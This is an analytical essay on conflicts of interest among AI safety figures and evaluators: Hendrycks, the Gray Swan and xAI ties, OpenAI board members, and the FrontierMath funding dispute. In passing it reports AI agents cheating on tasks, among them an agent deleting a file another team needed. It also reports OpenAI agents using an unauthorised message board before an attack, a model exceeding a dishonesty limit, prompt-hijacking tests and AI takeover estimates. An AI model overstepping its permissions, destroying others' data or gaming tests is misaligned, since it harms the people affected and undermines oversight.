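In the same statement, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay as an unpaid adviser "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". This wording understates the problem, because owning shares in a company that his bill might help was already an actual conflict of interest.

Hendrycks divested from Gray Swan two months before the veto, which removed his most obvious conflict of interest. Unless someone had promised him shares later, he would no longer profit if the bill brought the company more customers. Gray Swan did not announce who would receive his stake or whether he would be paid for it. If he sold it, the price might have reflected buyers' hopes that the bill would pass, but that would have given him no reason to keep campaigning after the sale.

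Hendrycks gave up the shares and kept campaigning, which is also evidence about his motives, since someone who supported the bill mainly to enrich himself would have had little reason to do that. But someone who wanted political influence more than money might have done the same, because the accusation was damaging his credibility with legislators.

Divestment had less effect on Hendrycks's other interests. As a founder of Gray Swan, he would still benefit in reputation if it succeeded. He also remained close to the other founders, with whom he had published research. Staying on as an adviser kept those relationships active and gave him a role in the company's products. Leaving altogether would have resolved the conflict more fully, but Gray Swan would have lost his expertise, and an unpaid adviser's wish for a friend's company to do well seems unlikely to have distorted a state law very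 much.

The remedy also came late, since Hendrycks had owned the stake when he testified and while his colleagues were advising Wiener on the text. Earlier disclosure would have let legislators ask about Gray Swan at the hearing. If he had divested before the company's launch, his opponents would have had much less to criticize.

Hendrycks may have gained more in reputation than he lost in money. The Astral Codex Ten account says he has a reputation for being "incorruptible", and its author first wrote that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after the accusations. After readers questioned this, the author added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million was the xAI equity Hendrycks says he declined. Declining the xAI equity and giving up the Gray Swan stake both removed a financial interest, but only giving up the stake was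 a response to the dispute over the bill.

### Grok 4 and the limits of an adviser's word

xAI had a better record on legislation than some of its rivals while Hendrycks was advising it. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and xAI supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The Astral Codex Ten account gives Hendrycks much of the credit for Musk's support, but this is the author's guess, and Musk had called for AI regulation long before he met Hendrycks.

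The company's record on publishing safety tests was worse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing their reports, but that xAI seemed to have skipped the report.

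Some critics went further and accused xAI of not testing the model at all for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Hendrycks denied this on X. Nolan reported that he said the company had tested Grok 4 on "dangerous capability evals". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible"*, reported that he called it "false" that xAI had done none. Neither version includes any results, and the second is narrower and sounds less reassuring, because a single test would make it true.

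Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Hendrycks's denial answered none of these questions. He may have been bound by confidentiality, and may have been entirely right, but even a reader who trusted him completely could not tell from his denial whether Grok 4 was safe.

The loudest critics worked for xAI's competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment for this reason, but that the matter was "not about competition". Barak and Marks complained mainly that xAI had published no safety documentation. Anyone could check that, so their employers' interests are not a good reason to doubt them. Hendrycks was vouching for work that outsiders could not see, so his tie to xAI matters more, even though xAI paid him a dollar and its rivals paid Barak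 and Marks salaries.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, covers the risks of malicious use and loss of control. Its publication made Hendrycks's claim more believable, but a document from August does not establish which tests xAI had run by early July. On this point the public still has little more than his word.

xAI published a new risk management framework with the card, about three months later than it had promised. For one of its safety limits, the company used MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Researchers at CAIS and Scale AI, including Hendrycks, had developed MASK, so his advice may well have influenced the framework. That would be a real achievement for an adviser, but it also gave him a new secondary interest, because a researcher gains recognition when a frontier AI company adopts his test.

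According to the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the framework set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50%, and a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. This is a reasonable argument for a different limit, but xAI made it only after exceeding the existing one. The essay also questions whether any test of this kind could provide strong evidence that a model is safe.

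xAI's reporting has become more detailed since then. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes assessments of the model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Hendrycks may have pushed for this from the inside, but there is a simpler explanation. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety information about their new models. If the law made the difference, Hendrycks may have done more for safety at xAI by campaigning for regulation in Sacramento than by advising the company, even though his own bill failed.

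A fair test of his influence would compare xAI's decisions with those it would have made without him. The best evidence would come from inside the company, such as a launch that xAI delayed or a safeguard it added because he objected. Advisers can seldom publish such evidence, so outsiders can hardly tell which advisers achieve a lot and which achieve nothing.

### Leaving the companies

In November 2026 Hendrycks announced that he no longer advises AI companies. That same month he led the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, which a critic could easily have dismissed if he had still been advising Anthropic's competitors. Leaving the posts weakens that objection but does not remove it, because he had worked with those companies for three years.

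That month, he also called for a pause in training frontier AI models, on a panel at the New York Times's DealBook conference (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This position is harder to explain as a favour to xAI, because a pause would restrict xAI as well as Anthropic. Another panellist, Max Hodak, objected that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

CAIS still has a connection to xAI. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim as its president. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes him as an early xAI employee who led work on the tools for training Grok. Early employees of AI companies usually receive shares. If Kim kept his, he could profit when xAI does well, regardless of what Hendrycks has given up. That would be a conflict of interest for CAIS, because it issued the statement on Anthropic, an xAI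 competitor.

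## Safety experts on OpenAI's board

Unlike an adviser such as Hendrycks, who can only try to persuade a company, a director can vote on its decisions. OpenAI has given board seats to three people known for their concern about AI safety. Each had another role or a personal tie that could conflict with their duties as a director, and they handled this in different ways.

| Expert | Joined | Other role or tie | Remedy |
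|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 | Ran a foundation that funded OpenAI, and later had a wife who co-founded Anthropic | Disclosure, then resignation from the board |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Co-founded Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models | Disclosure in some places |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | Advises a US agency that tests AI models | Recusal from part of his government work |

OpenAI was a nonprofit when Karnofsky joined. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. Most directors sit on both boards, but Kolter and Christiano vote only on the Foundation's.

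### Karnofsky and the $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation Karnofsky then ran, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, not on what the money would buy. The foundation took no shares in OpenAI.

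The same page also disclosed that Paul Christiano lived in Karnofsky's house, and that he and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the foundation. Before Karnofsky attended any board meeting, Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising partners, largely on the views of its technical advisers, and had discussed the grant with those advisers. It did not say whether Christiano and Dario Amodei had stayed out of those discussions.

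The foundation also worried, as it explained in a footnote, that a group which gets most of its money from one donor may end up accountable mainly to that donor. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources of money. But those sources also made it easier for OpenAI to ignore the foundation's advice, so Karnofsky had less leverage than the $30 million grant might suggest.

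In 2021 the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees launched Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board that year, citing a potential conflict of interest. Disclosure had been a reasonable remedy while his wife and brother-in-law worked for OpenAI, but it was not enough once his wife was running a competitor. Recusal would hardly have worked either. Directors discuss research plans, hiring and fundraising, all of which are useful to a rival, so he would have had to leave the room for most of each meeting.

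Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned a few days later. Adam D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

Some critics have argued online that losing the board seat destroyed most of the grant's value. A defender replied that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes, and that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The foundation had planned to review the partnership every year and ask whether it had changed anything concrete at OpenAI, but does not appear to have published the answers.

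### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member. When Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board that August, OpenAI (2024) still listed Altman on the committee. A chief executive who wants to launch a model on a certain date has a reason to judge its safety tests good enough, and other members may hesitate to disagree in front of him.

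A month later, Altman left the committee and it became an independent oversight body chaired by Kolter, as OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest. The committee also gained power. OpenAI (2025) said it had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

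The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this power one of their conditions for allowing OpenAI to restructure. Under the agreement, Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all meetings of the for-profit's board. He therefore has access to the for-profit's information without owing its investors the duty that a director would.

When O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, asked whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. He gave more detail in 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed a model in practice on many other occasions. He also said the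 company had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that any of these seats has changed what OpenAI does. But Kolter gave no details to show how much the delays mattered. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI respects the committee's judgement, or that the committee asked only for delays OpenAI could easily accept.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly. Its members work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It also pointed out that two directors who had recently joined both boards run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

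The power to delay releases would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious known accident, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during testing. OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board since May, and the coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about it before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

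The Foundation also has a financial conflict, because its shares in OpenAI Group are worth almost $200 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would have about $2 billion less to give to charity. Committee members would not lose that money personally, but they belong to a board that is responsible for it. Recusal cannot solve this problem, because every director of the Foundation has the same conflict.

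### Gray Swan's ranking of an OpenAI model

Kolter has a more personal conflict as a co-founder of Gray Swan, the start-up at the centre of the SB 1047 dispute. When OpenAI appointed him, it described him as Gray Swan's chief technical advisor, not as a co-founder. He is now Gray Swan's chief scientist. The company raised $40 million in May 2026. The announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as users of its platform and quoted Kolter without mentioning that he chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

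In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan also advertises its findings to AI companies as "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A model card is much the same as a system card. Kolter may therefore have to judge whether OpenAI has enough evidence that a model is safe when his own company supplied some of that evidence. He might trust Gray Swan's tests too readily. OpenAI's staff might also hesitate to drop a supplier whose co-founder reviews their work. Kolter could reduce these risks by leaving the room when the committee discusses Gray Swan's results or contracts, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any such arrangement.

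On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

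The tracker's home page does not mention Kolter or his position at OpenAI. It links to an independence policy, where such a disclosure would naturally go, but many people will see only the ranking. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. His article quotes Kolter as a co-founder of Gray Swan and calls the tracker independent, without mentioning OpenAI. Kolter's speaker biography on the software company Datadog's page *Zico Kolter* lists both roles, but readers need that information more when they see the ranking.

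The tie does not show that the ranking is wrong. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which would prevent it from hiding a bad score for OpenAI. Its other results do not simply follow its business interests either. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another benchmark, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. An Nvidia model did very badly on that test, even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan develop new benchmarks. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is also far too large for slightly lenient marking to explain. The order near the top is less certain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

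Any bias would more likely come from the design of the test. Gray Swan writes the scenarios and decides what counts as cheating. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly. Customers could also have an advantage without any favouritism, because a company that pays Gray Swan to find weaknesses can train its next model to avoid them, and that model may then do well on similar public tests. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use Gray Swan's platform, but the two companies may simply have built better models.

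A similar test by someone with no tie to either company would be the best check. AISI, the British government's evaluator, argues that people often see outside tests as legitimate because the testers are independent and have no conflicts of interest. Gray Swan's results can be accurate even though it doesn't meet that standard, but readers have to take more on trust.

### Christiano's recusal

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later joined the US government body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he is a senior technical adviser. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee while keeping his government job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the for-profit's board, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting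 observer there.

OpenAI had a legal reason to fill this position, because its restructuring agreements required it to name, by late October 2026, a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement.

The OpenAI Foundation stated in a footnote to its announcement that Christiano, as a government adviser, would recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Federal ethics law required some recusal anyway, because it generally bars officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they help to direct. CAISI does not appear to have published its own terms for the recusal, which leaves that one sentence in the footnote as the only public description.

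The recusal has to cover more than OpenAI's models to be effective. If Christiano helped CAISI test a Google model, a harsh verdict could benefit OpenAI. He might also see confidential details of Google's safeguards and then attend a meeting about OpenAI's. Staying out of all model evaluations avoids both problems.

It also deprives CAISI of Christiano's help with testing models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his work there included evaluating frontier models, among them models whose capabilities affect national security. CAISI can still ask him about ways to reduce risks. NIST, which houses CAISI, has published work on how AI models cheat in evaluations by exploiting loopholes. Christiano did foundational research on one of the main methods for training models with rewards, so he would be an obvious person to consult about a suspicious test result, but he can no longer help if that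 counts as a model evaluation.

The limits of the recusal are unclear. A general standard for testing AI models would apply to OpenAI as well as its competitors. If such a standard counts as an OpenAI-related matter, he may have little left to do at CAISI. If it doesn't, he could help write rules for a company he also helps oversee.

The footnote covers only his government role, not whether he will leave the room when OpenAI's directors discuss how to respond to a CAISI test, or how he will handle what he already knows about other companies' models. He cannot forget that information, though confidentiality rules presumably stop him from sharing it.

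The announcement also did not say when Christiano began talking to OpenAI about the seat or when he stopped working on evaluations. An official who hopes to join a company has a reason to treat it leniently even before it makes an offer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a similar gap in a standard for private evaluators, which does not check for recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. His example is an imaginary evaluator whose sister offers him a well-paid job at the company he is testing. There is no evidence that Christiano treated OpenAI leniently, but the dates would make it easier for readers to rule this out.

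### What his name does for OpenAI

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that joining the board was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI’s safety practices in particular". He did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He asked outsiders to judge all developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

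The OpenAI Foundation used Christiano's reputation more freely. It called him "an independent voice on whether the industry’s safeguards are adequate" and said that people who challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's experience would strengthen the board's oversight. This praise doesn't contradict Christiano, because it doesn't claim that he approves of the company. But many readers will assume that a prominent critic would not join a company he considered reckless.

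They should adjust only slightly, because he might well have accepted the seat at a company that worried him. Suppose he was one and a half times as likely to join if OpenAI's leaders would act on the committee's warnings than if they would ignore them. His decision would then be only as informative as the outsider's approval in the earlier example, which raised a listener's estimate from 30% to 39%. It would be even weaker evidence that OpenAI's current models are safe, because he joined partly to improve its safety work.

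### Has the seat silenced him?

Christiano's warnings have grown stronger since he joined the board, which suggests that the seat has not silenced him so far. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A week later he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). That wording might almost fit his earlier 4% estimate, but he also explained what had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

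Christiano also said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft, and that fixing it could take six to 12 months. He named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies where "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into internal systems. Stopping would cost OpenAI money, and loyalty to the company would discourage him from such criticism, so his willingness to make it is good evidence that he believes it.

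The test has limits, though. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but did not say where anyone stood. Outsiders would like to learn this from a director, but directors normally have to keep it confidential. His warnings, which concerned the whole industry, show that he can still criticise OpenAI in public, but not what he would do if the committee discovered a danger that the company wanted to keep secret. He had also been on the board for only about ten weeks. An outspoken director may even help OpenAI look open to criticism.

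### Should safety experts take these seats?

Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on reducing risks. It expected a board seat to let it encourage safety research from the inside, learn how the field worked and respond to unforeseen events. Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but its argument also depended on keeping the seat and on the company listening, and its representative had to leave after four years.

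Christiano makes a similar case more urgently. He believes the world needs domestic and international coordination, but that AI companies can already do a lot on their own by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks. If he is right, one well-informed director could do more good than another outside critic, especially on a committee that can delay a release.

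Critics of the 2017 grant think it strengthened a company that has made the world more dangerous. The grant's defender answered that OpenAI already existed and would have gone ahead without the money. That is a good reply to the claim that the foundation created the problem. But it weakens the claim that the foundation had much influence, because a company that hardly needs a funder can accept its money and credibility and ignore its advice.

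In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal authority to dismiss Altman, but nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. This is a warning that formal power may not be enough to enforce a decision. A committee might meet similar resistance if it tried to stop OpenAI's most profitable product for a year, though this is unlikely if it only delayed a model for two weeks.

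Nathan Calvin of Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he thought Kolter was a good choice and that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He said the safety commitments could be very important if board members took them seriously, but they could also remain "words on paper".

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when the committee had delayed releases or required safeguards, what staff the committee had, and how the company told it about accidents. OpenAI could publish much of this without revealing how its models work, and doing so would give outsiders some of the verifiable evidence that Christiano has asked them to use in judging the company.

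## The FrontierMath benchmark and its undisclosed sponsor

In 2024, more than 60 mathematicians helped Epoch AI build FrontierMath, a test of AI models, and many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for it. This case differs from most conflicts of interest, which the experts know about even when their audience does not. OpenAI also owned the questions and had access to most of the answers when it announced a record score on the test.

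### A test that looked independent

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. In late 2024 the best models were scoring above 90% on popular maths benchmarks, which left little room to measure further progress. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a much harder benchmark, with hundreds of new problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. A computer can check each answer, which is usually a large number or a complicated mathematical object, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. None of the six leading models that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

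A model that has seen the solutions during training can score well on problems without being able to solve them, so Epoch kept the problems secret and had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, contributors earned roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000, not counting reviewers or Epoch's staff.

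Epoch quoted Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, who have both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on the difficulty of FrontierMath problems. Tao called the problems he had seen "extremely challenging", and Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at. Epoch stated that both men had reviewed research-level problems, but readers could easily take their remarks to cover the whole benchmark. Only about a quarter of the problems were that hard, and another quarter were closer to the level of a mathematical olympiad.

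### How the sponsor's name came out

The first version of Epoch's paper, dated 7 November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch updated the paper that day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Readers could not tell from the acknowledgement that OpenAI owned the questions or could see the answers.

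In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's funding. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* gives the contractor's username as "Meemi". Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Later that month, Epoch published a fuller account of the arrangement.

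### A contract that forbade disclosure

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains the main terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before its November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

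A clause like this prevents disclosure, the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, and lets the sponsor decide when the public finds out. OpenAI may have wanted secrecy for an ordinary commercial reason, since competitors could have guessed from the sponsorship what kind of model it was building. But it also benefited from the delay, because FrontierMath looked like an independent test for six weeks.

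Epoch could have turned down the contract. Losing OpenAI's money might have ended the project, but Epoch had other support. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of about $4.1 million in April 2024 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Epoch could also have insisted on the right to name the sponsor once the benchmark was public, or at least to say that a company it could not name had paid for the work. METR had a similar right when Anthropic redacted its evidence, so readers knew something was missing.

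Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. This promise mattered most for the benchmark's reliability, but it was apparently only verbal. Epoch could have enforced a written promise more easily, though outsiders would still have had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

### Did OpenAI's access spoil the test?

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the model's development at all. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed that the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen.

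The economist Paul Romer thought Glazer was naive about incentives. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argues that a scientist caught lying used to lose their career, whereas a technology company may profit from a false claim that people believe just long enough for the company to beat its rivals. His argument is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's incentives to keep it honest, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lied.

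OpenAI could also have gained from the problems without training on them. Engineers try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise its score, so a company that can run a hard test whenever it likes learns more from it than a rival that sees one result per finished model. Commenters on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* disagreed about how much this advantage mattered, and one doubted that it mattered much because OpenAI could have hired its own mathematicians with little delay.

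As a safeguard, Epoch planned to reserve a held-out set of problems for independent testing. Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Epoch later said it was finalising a set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The safeguard was therefore not in place when OpenAI announced its score.

Romer objected that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 questions, while its competitors would not see them. Withholding the solutions would still prevent OpenAI from training on them by accident, so the company would have to cheat deliberately. The set was also small, so a model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score somewhere between 13% and 37% on it. Epoch could have used the set to catch a model that had memorised the other answers, but not one that had gained only a few points.

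The public version of o3 scored lower in Epoch's test than the 25% OpenAI had advertised. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the two tests used different sets of 180 and 290 problems. The public model was also smaller than an earlier version that another organisation had tested. OpenAI's December 2024 results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The gap was similar for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% by OpenAI's count and 11% by Epoch's, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch does not appear to have tested the version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December, so OpenAI's own report is still the only public evidence for the 25%.

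Errors in the problems have mattered more than anything OpenAI is known to have done. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

These mistakes could help settle whether there was cheating. Where the recorded answer was wrong, a model that had memorised it would have repeated the mistake, while a model that solved the problem correctly would have lost the point. A few matches could be coincidence, since a model may make the same error as the problem's author, but dozens would be hard to explain that way. Epoch does not seem to have published a comparison of the model's answers with the incorrect recorded ones.

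### Did Epoch wrong its contributors?

Besiroglu said Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but had not done so systematically and had not named the company. He blamed the contract for the secrecy about OpenAI, but Epoch later acknowledged the contract had allowed it to tell every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch agreed that it should have communicated more systematically, but did not explain why it hadn't. The staff who recruited mathematicians may not have known the terms of the contract, or Epoch may have worried that mathematicians would refuse to take part.

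Knowing about OpenAI's role could have affected a mathematician's decision to contribute. Some people will work for less if they think they are helping a nonprofit. Others worry about the dangers of AI and would not want to help OpenAI improve its models. Contributors also lent their reputations to the benchmark, and they could not disclose OpenAI's role to colleagues or journalists without knowing about it. They needed to know before they started work, because they could not take a problem back after OpenAI had seen it.

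At least one contributor had guessed the sponsor. They wrote in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* that the project clearly had an industry sponsor if one read between the lines, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. They drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and later decided that staying had been right. A mathematician who knew less about AI companies would have been less likely to guess, and contributors should be told whom they are working for.

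The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was angrier. He had told *Science* that if AI could get anywhere on the benchmark's problems, it would be "game over for mathematicians". In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), an online discussion, he wrote that he had been "tricked" into saying this and that the whole affair was a publicity stunt.

Jason Rute, an AI researcher who mentioned his own conflicts of interest, thought Buzzard had a point, because Epoch had made the benchmark sound harder than it was. But he thought people were being too harsh on Epoch. He argued that AI companies had long had access to public benchmarks, and people had more or less trusted them not to train on the answers. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that OpenAI cheated, but it does not answer the contributors' complaint, because people who write a public benchmark know that any company can use it.

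### Did the public get a false picture?

Until 20 December, readers of Epoch's announcement could not have known that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would rank, had paid for it. For another month they could learn of OpenAI's "support", but not that OpenAI owned the questions. Epoch said it had "not communicated clearly enough". That is too mild, because before the November announcement Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name it, so it knew it was leaving the sponsor out.

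OpenAI presented the o3 score without breaking it down by difficulty, so viewers could not tell how many of the solved problems were research-level. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about human-level AI, told Fortune that the presentation was "manipulative and disgraceful" and made OpenAI look closer to achieving human-level AI than it was (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

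The score correctly suggested where AI was heading. Epoch AI (2026) reported that by January 2026 models had together solved 17 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a harder extension of the benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* cites results from later in 2026, including an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Even so, people who saw the 25% figure in December 2024 deserved to know that OpenAI had run the test itself, on questions it owned.

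### Has Epoch kept its promises?

In January 2025, Epoch promised to disclose industry sponsorship and data access publicly without waiting to be asked, and it has mostly done so. The benchmark's current page names OpenAI as a funder with exclusive access to "a subset" of the problems, and links to a conflict of interest statement. "A subset" is accurate but understates OpenAI's access, which originally covered the solutions to about 250 of the 300 commissioned problems. The statement gives these numbers, but in June 2026 it still had the placeholder "XX-XX-25" instead of a version's date, so readers could not tell which problems it covered.

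Epoch also says openly that OpenAI commissioned Tier 4. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and that Epoch withholds both for the other 20. This answers Romer's objection for those 20 problems.

Epoch's funders page lists OpenAI's payments for the original benchmark and for two projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. The page gives most large donations to the dollar but no amounts for any company, so readers cannot work out how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. Epoch commits on the page to disclosing "any research sponsorship" from industry, but says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, a secondary interest that readers would be unlikely to discover otherwise.

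Epoch AI's newer benchmark avoids much of the original problem because it consists of questions that nobody has solved, so no sponsor can have the answers in advance. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* names its funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line. OpenAI has also paid for work on the benchmark. Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions, but promises to offer it uniformly and never exclusively. Buyers must tell both Epoch and the mathematician who contributed a problem if their model solves it, and contributors remain free to work on their own problems.

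Epoch also promised that all contributors could see information about industry funding and data access before taking part. Outsiders cannot tell from its website whether Epoch has kept this promise, but they could easily check if it published the information it gives mathematicians when recruiting them.

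## What disclosure rules require

Epoch AI did not promise to name its industry sponsors until after a public dispute, and little except its reputation holds it to that promise. Medical journals, advertising regulators and governments have stronger rules, but none of these would normally require someone who signs an open letter about AI to disclose that they own shares in an AI company.

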